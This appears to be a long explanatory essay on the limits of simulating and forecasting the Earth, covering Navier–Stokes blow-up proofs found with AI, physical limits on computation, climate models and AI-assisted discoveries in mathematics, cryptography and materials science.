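So far, the difficulty has been that a small error in the starting state grows. In 2026 mathematicians and AI systems proved that the standard equations of fluid flow can fail even when the start is perfectly known. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the Navier–Stokes equations are

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u** + **f**,  ∇·**u** = 0

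Here **u** is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and **f** is the outside force. The second equation means that the fluid keeps its volume. The term (**u**·∇)**u** describes how the flow carries its own motion along, which can concentrate that motion in a smaller and smaller region. Viscosity spreads the motion out. If it doesn't do so fast enough, the speed at some point becomes infinite after a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. Whether a flow that starts smooth could blow up was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

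OpenAI announced a proof on 8 September that a blow-up can happen if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. A hundred of them started with the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and the agents found a blow-up there after about 50 hours. In the final result, a vortex spirals inwards while stretching and thinning. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step.

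The idea of using a force came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, explains that the method builds a solution in stages. Each stage adds a finer ripple to the flow, chosen so that the force needs only a tiny correction. After infinitely many stages, the flow blows up while the force stays smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used the same idea, with heavy help from AI, to prove a forced blow-up for the Euler equations. They released their proof a day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the approach after hearing of their work. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work before its release.

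Many mathematicians considered the forced version less interesting because the force has to be so contrived. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's blow-up disappears without its force. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof, also checked in Lean, that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. They and Matei Coiculescu did the same for the Euler equations.

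The unforced Navier–Stokes proof takes a different approach, described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026). A computer first found an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller sizes, and a rigorous argument then showed that an exact solution lies close to it. If each repetition is half the size of the one before, the equations require it to move twice as fast and last a quarter as long. The total duration is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 times the first, so infinitely many repetitions fit into a finite time.

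Real air would stop following these equations early and would never reach infinite speed. If the first pattern moves at 10 metres per second, five repetitions bring it to 320, close to the speed of sound. Air compresses strongly at such speeds, but the equations assume that it cannot. Even if the pattern kept shrinking, it would eventually become as small as the distance a molecule travels between collisions, about 70 nanometres, and at that scale air cannot be treated as a continuous fluid.

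The proofs also concern specially constructed flows, and do not show that ordinary weather ever comes close to one. Weather models, whose grid cells are kilometres wide, could not represent the final stages of a blow-up anyway. Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote on the social network Mathstodon that a blow-up would not radically change how people model weather or climate. Engineers reacted similarly. Kovac's *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* quotes Justin Beroz, who runs a company specialising in turbulence, as saying that the breakthrough changes "not much".

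A blow-up is not an extreme case of the butterfly effect either. Tao (2026) explained in another post that, in the forced construction, the large-scale flow amplifies the small ripples, which have almost no effect on it. Forecast errors instead spread from small eddies to large ones.

The result means that nobody can guarantee that a computer following these equations exactly from every smooth start, with enough digits and short enough steps, will reach any chosen later time. It also leaves open what the equations predict after a blow-up. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), written before the proofs, distinguishes the case in which the flow can continue in only one way from the case in which it can continue in several. In the second case, even a perfectly known start would not determine the later flow of the idealised fluid. Working out what real air does where these equations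 blow up would require a more complete description that includes compression and, in the end, molecules.

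## The Earth atom by atom

A simulation of the air has to follow its molecules where the equations of fluid flow fail. An exact simulation of the Earth would also have to follow the atoms in the oceans, the rocks and the metal core, which outnumber those in the air by more than 500,000 to one.

### Atoms, bits and steps

The Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimates in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a kilogram of ordinary matter contains roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, so the planet contains about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

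A first estimate can treat atoms as classical particles, each described by six numbers for its position and velocity. A 64-bit number can specify each position coordinate, anywhere in the Earth, to within a hundredth of an atom's width. Six such numbers, plus a few bits to identify the element, come to about 400 bits per atom, or 4 × 10⁵² bits for the planet.

Simulating one second in steps of one femtosecond takes 10¹⁵ steps. At 100 operations per atom per step, the figure Ceperley assumed for simple forces, simulating the Earth for that second takes 10⁶⁷ operations. The supercomputer LineShine would need 1.4 × 10⁴¹ years to perform them, about 10³¹ times the age of the universe.

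Even this simulation would not be exact, because the atoms move chaotically. If errors double every picosecond, as assumed earlier for proteins, keeping them small for one second would take about 10¹² extra bits per number, one for each doubling. The state would then fill 6 × 10⁶² bits, and each arithmetic operation would take at least ten billion times as long. The 400-bit version could at best get averages such as temperatures and pressures right.

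### Quantum states and Feynman's simulator

Atoms obey quantum mechanics, so the amount of information needed to describe their joint state grows exponentially with the number of atoms, as it does for the electrons in nitrogenase's metal cluster. Lloyd (1996) gives the example of 40 particles that each have two possible spin states. Recording their joint state takes 2⁴⁰ (about 10¹²) numbers, and calculating how it changes involves a table with about 10²⁴ entries. For 10⁵⁰ such particles, the state would take 2 to the power of 10⁵⁰ numbers to record, a count with about 3 × 10⁴⁹ digits.

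In *Simulating Physics with Computers* (1982), the physicist Richard Feynman asked whether a computer could avoid this growth and still do "exactly the same as nature". His rule was that the computer could grow only in proportion to the region of space and time it simulates. A computer that stores a probability for every arrangement of the particles breaks this rule, because even 20 particles that can each be in any of 100 places have 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ arrangements.

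Feynman described a way to simulate processes that involve ordinary chance, such as the spread of smoke, without calculating the probabilities. The computer draws random numbers so that each outcome occurs as often as it does in nature. Repeating the run many times and counting the outcomes then gives an estimate of the probabilities. The method generally fails for quantum systems, because the contributions to a quantum probability can cancel.

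Feynman proposed building the computer out of quantum parts, so that its state grows in the same way as the state it simulates. He conjectured that one kind of quantum machine could imitate every other quantum system. Lloyd showed in 1996 how to do this for systems in which each particle interacts with only a few others at a time. The machine divides time into short slices and applies the interactions in each slice one after another.

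This greatly reduces the memory needed. The Earth has about 1.8 × 10⁵¹ electrons. A quantum computer could represent them all with 3.5 × 10⁵³ qubits, using 64 for each of an electron's three coordinates and one for its spin. That is only about nine times the number of bits in the classical description, and the nuclei would add little.

A quantum simulator would still have to work through the Earth's evolution in time steps, each shorter than a femtosecond because electrons move faster than nuclei. Measuring the qubits at the end would give one possible Earth, drawn with the right probability, but would not show which possibility the real Earth will follow.

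Feynman also noted that an exact simulation would require that a finite number of logical operations be enough to determine everything in a finite region. Current physics does not meet this condition because it treats space as continuous.

### Physical limits on computers

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that only logical operations that lose information must give off a minimum amount of heat. The mathematician John von Neumann had speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must do so. The laws of motion never merge two different states into one, so when a computer erases a bit, turning both 0 and 1 into 0, the difference between them must remain somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. This raises the molecules' entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and so produces at least *kT* ln 2 of heat at temperature *T*.

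At room temperature, Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. If each of the 10⁶⁷ operations erased one bit, a single simulated second would produce as much heat as the Sun gives off in 2.4 trillion years. But the limit applies only to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can perform any calculation with reversible operations, which erase nothing. In practice, such a computer would still have to erase the errors it corrects.

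A computer's energy limits its speed. In the 1960s Hans Bremermann estimated this limit by dividing the energy equivalent of a computer's entire mass, *mc*², by Planck's constant *h*, which gives a frequency. For one kilogram, the limit is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle, but Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin later proved a similar limit. A quantum system with average energy *E* needs at least *h*/(4*E*) to change into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the first. Lloyd applied this to a one-kilogram computer and obtained 4*mc*²/*h*, or 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor has less energy and runs more slowly.

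The limit on memory comes from entropy. A system with *W* distinguishable states can store log₂ *W* bits, and its maximum entropy is *k* ln *W*. Lloyd approximated the maximum for one kilogram of matter in one litre by supposing that all the matter turns into light. The light would have a temperature of 590 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares a computer in this state to a thermonuclear explosion. The light's entropy would be 4*E*/3*T*, or 2 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin. Dividing by *k* ln 2 gives 2 × 10³¹ bits.

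*Computational capacity of the universe* extends the limits on operations and memory to everything that light could have reached since the Big Bang. The energy in that region is roughly its energy density ρ*c*² times its volume *c*³*t*³, where *t* is the age of the universe. Dividing by ħ (Planck's constant over 2π) gives the operations per second, and multiplying by *t* gives the total, ρ*c*⁵*t*⁴/ħ, or about 10¹²⁰ operations. The matter and light in the region could store about 10⁹⁰ bits.

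The classical simulation of the Earth fits within these limits. Simulating the planet's whole 4.5-billion-year history would take about 10⁸⁴ operations. But an ordinary computer made from all the matter in the universe could not store the full quantum state of 300 two-state particles, even if each number in that state took only one bit. Lloyd estimates that gravity might raise the universe's memory to 10¹²⁰ bits, enough for only 100 more particles.

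### Memory or speed

To run in real time, the classical simulation of the Earth needs 10⁶⁷ operations per second on 4 × 10⁵² bits, or 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each bit. Existing computers perform far fewer operations per bit of memory. The German supercomputer JUPITER has 23,536 processors with 216 gigabytes of memory each (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025, *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*). It performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 25 for each bit. If it used all its memory to simulate atoms, the simulation would run about ten trillion times slower than real time.

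For a computer near the physical limits, memory is a tighter constraint than speed. Lloyd estimates that ordinary matter storing one bit per atom could perform about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, four times as many as the simulation needs. His ultimate computer could perform about 100,000 times as many operations per bit per second as the simulation needs. The table gives the mass of computer needed to meet each requirement.

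| Computer | Mass needed for memory | Mass needed for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per atom | 4 × 10²⁷ kg (670 Earths) | 10²⁷ kg (170 Earths) |
| Lloyd's limits, all matter turned into light | 2 × 10²¹ kg (slightly more than the oceans) | 2 × 10¹⁶ kg (less than twice Mars's moon Phobos) |

Nobody knows how to build anything like the second computer, and cooling it may be impossible. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would produce 4 × 10²⁶ watts of heat in each kilogram, slightly more than the Sun's total output.

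### Vazza's estimates

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) arrived at much larger numbers in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, a paper on whether our universe could be a computer simulation. He assumed that a simulation must store as much information as its subject could possibly contain, and calculated that amount using the Bekenstein bound, which limits the information in a sphere according to its radius and energy. He then multiplied the number of bits by an energy of *kT* ln 2, with *T* set to 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space.

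At full resolution, the smallest length is the Planck length, 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. Vazza also considered a less demanding version, with the coarsest grid that would agree with experiments. He based this grid on neutrinos from distant galaxies, which pass through the Earth with energies of up to about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, corresponding to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres. He reduced the information in proportion to the area of the smallest element.

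| Simulation | Smallest length (metres) | Information (bits) | Energy to record it once (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Earth, full resolution | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | about 3 × 10⁵² |
| Earth, neutrino resolution | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |

The full-resolution Earth would need about as much energy as pulling the Milky Way apart, and Vazza assumes that every time step needs that much again. The neutrino version would need only about two minutes of sunlight, but it would run too slowly. Each time step must be about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds to follow the neutrinos. On a small black hole, the fastest conceivable computer, one simulated second would take between 14 million and 100 million years. If the steps could be as long as 10⁻²⁰ seconds, it would still take between 40 seconds and about three hours.

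These figures do not establish the minimum resources needed to simulate the Earth. The Bekenstein bound is the most information that a sphere of the Earth's size and energy could hold, and a description of the actual planet may need far less. The estimates also relate only loosely to a real program. The neutrino version has only about 17 bits per atom, far fewer than the 400 above, even though its smallest length is trillions of times shorter than an atom. Counting energy for every bit at every step also assumes that the computer erases its whole memory each time. Vazza acknowledges that reversible computers exist in theory but replies that correcting errors always requires some erasing. That is true, but the computer would have to erase only the errors, not its whole memory.

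Eliott Edge and Chad Brown published a reply under the same title, *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2026). In their post *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they call Vazza's work technically impressive but argue that it does not address the basic premise of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation hypothesis. Their objection concerns whether we live in a simulation and does not change the resources needed to simulate a planet in our own universe.

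Engineering limits are much tighter than the ones Vazza used. He cites a 1999 study by Anders Sandberg, which concluded that a computer the size of Jupiter could store about 10⁴⁷ bits, allowing for cooling and communication. The classical description of the Earth needs 400,000 times as many.

### No measurement can read the starting state

A larger computer would not help anyone find out what state the Earth is in. Quantum mechanics limits how precisely the state of even a single atom can be known. Locating a silicon atom to within a picometre, roughly the precision of the 64-digit numbers above, makes its velocity uncertain by at least 1,100 metres per second. That is almost four times the atom's typical speed in any one direction at room temperature.

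The wave function is even harder to determine. Suppose a particle is in an unknown combination of spin up and spin down. A measurement gives either "up" or "down" and leaves the particle in that state, so a second measurement reveals nothing more about the original state. With 10,000 particles prepared in the same way, physicists could estimate the probability of "up" to within about half a percentage point. But there is only one Earth, and the no-cloning theorem rules out any device that copies an unknown quantum state.

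Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that no measurement can extract more than *n* bits from *n* qubits. The wave function of 300 two-state particles takes 2³⁰⁰ numbers to write down, but measuring the particles yields at most 300 bits. Nobody could therefore measure the Earth's actual quantum state and load it into a quantum simulator, though the simulator could start from a plausible state that agrees with everything people have measured.

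### A simulator that includes itself

A computer on the Earth is part of the planet, so an exact simulation of the Earth has to include the computer's own atoms. If the computer stores one bit per atom and needs 400 bits to describe each atom, it can't store even its own state. A shorter description would be possible, because a good chip gives the same results whatever its individual atoms are doing, but that description would leave out part of the state. A computer on another planet would avoid this problem as long as it didn't affect the Earth.

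A computer that simulates itself would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) argues that, because of limits on prediction, a simulation of part of one's own universe cannot evolve identically to the original.

In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, David Wolpert (2024) proved that the endless regress is avoidable, assuming that a computer can calculate how the universe changes and that the universe can contain a computer that runs any program, with as much memory as it needs. The proof uses a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can work with a complete copy of its own code without containing an endless series of copies. So for any future moment, some program will calculate the state of the whole universe at that moment, including the computer running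 the program.

A computer on Earth cannot finish calculating the state of the whole planet at a given moment until after that moment has passed. If it finished in time, its memory at that moment would have to contain a complete description of itself and everything else on Earth, and that description would be too large to fit.

In one of Wolpert's examples, a computer records the state of its surroundings at the start, then only counts until a chosen moment. After that, it calculates what the surroundings were like at that moment. It can easily include its own state, because its memory held only the starting data and the count. Wolpert calls this a mild form of cheating, but it satisfies the theorem.

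The proof is rigorous, but Wolpert does not claim that our universe meets its assumptions, and no computer on the Earth has unlimited memory. The Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) highlights his conclusion that simulations within simulations need not become weaker at each level, but that conclusion depends on the same assumptions. The delay matters more for prediction. No computer, however fast, can forecast the complete state of a universe that contains it, but the result does not rule out forecasting part of that universe.

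An earlier theorem does concern partial forecasts. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proved that for any device that answers yes-or-no questions about the world, there is a question it cannot reliably answer. One such question is "Will you answer no to this question?" Whichever answer the device gives, the other is correct. Wolpert makes this a question about the physical world by asking whether the universe will later be in a state that cannot follow from the device showing "yes".

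The device fails even if its programmers give it the correct answer in advance. The proof does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of the computer, so it contradicts Laplace even for a deterministic universe. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) derives similar limits for devices that observe, control, predict or remember, in any universe that can contain them.

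But the theorem guarantees only that each device fails on some question, and the question used in the proof is about the device's own answer. The theorem therefore has the same weakness as Gorard's slowdown theorem, where the experiment is designed to contradict the forecast. Wolpert also proved that for any particular question, some device answers it correctly, though the proof doesn't show how to build one. He points out that the limits often don't matter, because people want answers to particular questions rather than to all of them.

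A forecast that affects its own subject can still be right. Suppose 10,000 drivers would normally use a road, but one driver stays away for every two cars that the published forecast predicts. If the forecast is 10,000, only 5,000 drivers come. A correct forecast *x* must satisfy *x* = 10,000 − *x*/2, so it is about 6,667.

### Earth models that run

In practice, models of the Earth divide the air and oceans into cells and store a few average values for each one. Klocke and colleagues used a model called ICON, with cells 1.25 kilometres wide and 90 layers of air. It includes the atmosphere, land, vegetation, ocean and sea ice, and calculates how water, energy and carbon move between them. The full state consists of 7.9 × 10¹¹ numbers, which take up about six terabytes. The model updates the air every 10 simulated seconds and the ocean every 60.

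On 20,480 of JUPITER's processors, the model simulated 145.7 days for each real day. The group calculated this speed from a run of three simulated hours that saved results only at the end, and they left out the time needed to start the model. They planned to use the same set-up to simulate 13 months.

| Model | Cell width | Parts included | Computer | Simulated days per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
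| ICON, full version | 1.25 km | Air, land, vegetation, ocean, carbon | JUPITER | 145.7 |
| ICON, simpler version | 1.25 km | Air, land, ocean | LUMI | 69 |
| SCREAM | 3.25 km | Air, land | Frontier | 458 |
| NICAM | 3.5 km | Air, land | Fugaku | about 365 |

Halving the width of the cells takes about eight times as much computing, because there are four times as many cells and the time steps have to be half as long. On this basis, Klocke and colleagues estimate that SCREAM would simulate only 26 days per day of computing with cells 1.25 kilometres wide. NICAM has also run with cells just 220 metres wide, but its speed at that size is not available.

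Longer simulations use larger cells. *Evaluating local climate in global storm-resolving models with the Köppen-Geiger classification* (2026) analyses two 30-year simulations that start in January 2020, with greenhouse gases rising as in a standard scenario. One used ICON, with atmospheric cells about 10 kilometres wide. The other used IFS-FESOM, which combines a European weather model with an ocean model, and its atmospheric cells were about 9 kilometres wide. Both had ocean cells about 5 kilometres wide.

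The European Union's Destination Earth programme uses models of this kind for what it calls digital twins of the planet. A digital twin combines a detailed model with observations so that people can study, for example, how a particular flood would change in a warmer climate. It has a limited number of variables, so despite the name it is not a copy of the Earth.

Researchers want about 3,000 simulated days per day for simulations of several centuries. Klocke and colleagues estimate that ICON could reach this speed with grid cells around 40 kilometres wide. At 145.7 simulated days per day, simulating one century would take about eight months on most of JUPITER.

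### What replaces the missing detail

A model has to represent anything smaller than a cell with a formula, called a parametrization. For example, clouds may cover only part of a cell 100 kilometres wide. One common formula estimates the cloudy fraction as 1 − √((1 − *H*)/(1 − *H*₀)), where *H* is the average relative humidity and *H*₀ is the humidity at which clouds begin to form. With *H* at 90% and *H*₀ at 80%, the formula gives a cloud cover of 29%.

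A model with cells about a kilometre wide can represent thunderstorms directly, so it needs fewer formulas. ICON can therefore simulate how the sun heats the land, how this sets off an afternoon storm, and how the rain affects the plants. But it still needs formulas for small gusts and cloud droplets. A cloudy cell 1.25 kilometres wide and 200 metres deep contains about 3 × 10¹⁶ droplets, too many for the model to follow individually.

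The same cell contains about 8 × 10³³ molecules of air, which the model replaces with about a dozen numbers, such as temperature, pressure and wind speed. This works because collisions quickly spread energy among the molecules, and averages over so many molecules follow the laws of fluid flow whatever each molecule does.

The air and oceans contain about 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ atoms, so ICON has one variable for every 2 × 10³⁵ of them. Each of its time steps lasts at least 10¹⁶ femtoseconds. ICON therefore needs about 3 × 10⁵¹ times fewer updates than a simulation that moves every atom in the air and oceans each femtosecond. It also leaves out the mantle and core, which hold about 99% of the planet's atoms but hardly change over the decades that climate scientists study.

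This coarse-graining is approximate, whereas the one for Rule 146 was exact. No known law determines the clouds in a cell from its average humidity alone, so different models use different formulas. Models with smaller cells can replace some of these formulas with direct calculation, but the amount of computation rises quickly. With cells 1.25 metres wide and the same number of layers, JUPITER would take about 19,000 years to simulate a single day.

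## Proofs, materials and medicines found with AI

People looking for a new material or medicine usually need a candidate that works and a reliable way to test it, not an exact simulation. AI systems now produce candidates much faster than people could, so the pace of discovery increasingly depends on how fast those candidates can be tested. A computer can usually test a proof or a code-breaking method, but a new material has to be made in a laboratory and a medicine has to be given to patients.

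### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known open problem in algebra, is false. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. The coordinates may be complex numbers. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant can be calculated from the formulas. If it is never zero, the map always sends two points that are close enough together to different places. The conjecture was that the map would then send any two points to different places, however far apart they were, and so could be reversed.

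The counterexample sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a point with the following three coordinates, where *u* = 1 + *xy*:

*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(1 + 3*u*)

*y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(1 + 3*u*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). For the second point, *u* is −1/2, so the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two give zero. A reader can check the rest by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, and they note that other computer checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

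Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why finding the map is far harder than checking it. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has 360. For the determinant to be constant, up to 1,329 terms must cancel. Even if each coefficient could take only three values, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try. Tao considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would find this map.

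Mathematicians have since found a structure that explains the cancellations. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A cubic with three different roots can come from three such pairs, depending on which root belongs to the linear factor. This is why three points can go to the same place. After a small change to the factors, we can still tell which root belongs to which factor, so nearby points stay apart. A mathematician who started from this construction would have had far fewer possibilities to check. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

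### Attacks on HAWK and AES

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, designed to be secure even against quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack. Finding, developing and checking it took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage.

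HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular arrangement of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had shown that an attacker could break the scheme more quickly by finding a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but nobody knew whether one could be found in practice. Several copies of the model worked on the problem together. One rejected the idea as infeasible, but another made it work. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly helped to organise the project.

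For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack reduces the expected work by a factor of 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. The work still grows exponentially with the size of the key, so larger keys remain impractical to break. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which removes much of its advantage over other schemes.

The researchers could test the HAWK attack by running it, but they could not run the model's second result, an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The weakened version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier ones, but the attacker must first obtain the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Even if the supercomputer LineShine could encrypt one message per operation, it would need about 585,000 years to produce them.

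The Anthropic researchers therefore had to check the reasoning. The model found the attack in a week, and two people needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. They were not cryptographers, so specialists might have been quicker. A proof written for a computer to check, like the one for the forced Navier–Stokes blow-up, can greatly reduce this work.

Search is still the main limit in mathematics and cryptography, and human checking is a growing second limit. The successful cases don't show how often a search of the same size finds nothing. The early AES runs ended with messages that the cipher was too well studied to improve on, and the model continued only after the researcher insisted on new ideas.

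### Catalogues of computed materials

A compound of several elements is stable if no mixture of other substances made from the same atoms has lower energy. Researchers calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT) and list the stable compounds in databases. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) describes Alexandria, one of the largest of these databases. Alexandria contains about 15 million DFT calculations and lists 193,416 stable compounds, along with more than 400 million candidate structures from learned force models.

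Google DeepMind's GNoME project predicted 2.2 million new crystals in 2023 and classed 380,000 of them as stable. The Chinese-language book *自主科學發現的時代* (2026) reports that outside researchers have made 736 of the stable ones, about one in 500. Nobody has tried to make most of the rest. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a critique by Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, who found little evidence that the candidates were at once new, credible and useful.

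Energies from standard DFT methods typically have errors of tens of millielectronvolts (meV) per atom (43 meV is about 1 kcal/mol). Many compounds are classed as stable by a smaller margin than that. The calculations also assume perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, whereas most laboratories make crystals in hot furnaces. At 1,000 °C, mixing two elements at random lowers the free energy by up to 76 meV for each atom mixed, which can outweigh the energy advantage of an ordered arrangement.

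Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 three-element compounds that databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, then used X-rays to find out how the atoms were arranged.

| Result | Number of compounds |
|---|---|
| A predicted stable structure formed | 6 |
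| Another ordered structure formed with the same composition | 2 |
| Elements mixed at random where the prediction had them in order | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture formed | 1 |
| The sample separated into several substances | 11 |
| The group could not identify what formed | 4 |

The X-ray data could not rule out the predicted order in three of the ten disordered cases, because elements such as iron and cobalt scatter X-rays almost identically. Three of the eight compounds that formed turned out to be in the literature already. Three others, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were entirely new.

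The group could have avoided some of the failures without a more accurate calculation. Eleven of the 34 candidates passed three tests: one large database listed them as stable, a neural network gave them less than a 20% chance of being disordered, and a learned force model predicted that small vibrations would not pull them apart. Eight of the 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the group identified these tests from the same 34 results, so the tests may work less well on new candidates. Of the 31 candidates that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

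Success in making a predicted compound depends heavily on its type. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project by Romain Gautier and others, who chose compounds from one well-understood chemical family and made 15 of 16 in the predicted form. Another group tried to make 15 sulfides and selenides, and none formed.

### Finding a way to make a compound

A stable compound may still be hard to make. Pires and colleagues calculated what happens when any two of Alexandria's stable compounds come into contact, which gave 17.4 billion reactions. The calculations took 15,533 processor-core hours, less than 1% of the time used by the best calculation for the FeMo-co model.

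For barium titanate, a common ceramic, the database contains 23.4 million pairs of starting compounds with barium, titanium and enough oxygen. In 688,006 of these, all the barium and titanium end up in the barium titanate. Only 284 leave a by-product that is easy to remove, and six leave none. Four of the six are known methods, and one of the other two depends on an error in the database.

Ranking the reactions by energy released alone did worse than chance at identifying the starting compounds chemists used in published recipes, because the most energetic reactions often involve materials that nobody handles in air.

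The group therefore gave the database to an AI agent that could also search the literature. When they asked for a new solar-cell material made of cheap, non-toxic elements, it first chose a compound of strontium, tin and sulphur. It then rejected that compound because the reaction releases only 6 millielectronvolts per atom, too little to keep the strontium and tin from mixing. After four minutes and 20 seconds it proposed Sr₂ZnP₂, which chemists had made once, in 2011, with half the zinc sites empty. The agent predicted a band gap of 1.63 electronvolts, and a later calculation by the group gave 1.50. A laboratory would still have to make the compound with its zinc sites filled and test it in a solar cell. Pires and colleagues point out that materials science has no equivalent of a proof checker and that testing a synthesis often takes weeks.

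Other AI models have also been better at proposing materials than at finding ways to make them. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, seven models searched for insulating materials that conduct heat well, for use in computer chips. They each found between 1.3 and 4.0 new materials per run according to calculations, but together they found only one with a plausible way to make it.

### The dispute over the A-Lab

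In 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted. AI programs chose the recipes and interpreted the X-ray measurements. Chemistry World reports that the laboratory ran for 17 days and performed 21 experiments a day, or about 360 in all.

Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the compounds were new. They thought about two thirds were probably known materials with randomly mixed elements, which the A-Lab's software had identified as new, ordered compounds. Scientists had already reported most of the others.

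The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) published *Author Correction* in January 2026. They wrote that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They checked the measurements by hand and reduced the count to 36 successes out of 57. Four results were inconclusive, and one compound had been in the training data by mistake. The revised count still includes partly disordered versions of the intended compounds, according to Di Gianluca and colleagues.

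The A-Lab therefore showed that a robotic laboratory can quickly make many specified compounds, at roughly ten experiments per success. It is much weaker evidence that such a laboratory can discover new compounds. Its weakness was in identifying the products, not in the number of experiments it ran.

Practical problems also reduce the number of useful results. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) began with about 500 computed candidates, narrowed them to 80, and selected 24 with similar recipes. Eight of the 24 samples stuck to their crucibles and could not be analysed. Seven of the remaining 16 formed, and six of those were already in the literature, according to Di Gianluca and colleagues.

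### How many experiments AI saves

The Berkeley group's newer laboratory works inside a sealed, air-free box. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used the laboratory to look for solid materials that conduct lithium ions, which could replace the liquid in batteries. They made and tested 352 samples over 53 days in late 2025. AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5 designed 263 of them, and people designed the rest.

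None of the first 77 samples, which people designed, met the group's targets for conductivity and purity. One of the first 75 samples that the agents proposed met them, as did four of the last 75. These numbers are small. Even if the agents hadn't improved at all, the last 75 would do at least this much better than the first 75 about 18% of the time.

One of the best materials came from a compound of lithium, manganese, scandium and chlorine that conducted poorly in an early test. An agent noticed signs that the ingredients had not fully reacted, and raised the furnace temperature in steps from 450 to 550 °C. A slightly different version of the compound then conducted about three times as well. Another promising sample probably got much of its conductivity from an impurity, which the agents never managed to remove without losing the conductivity.

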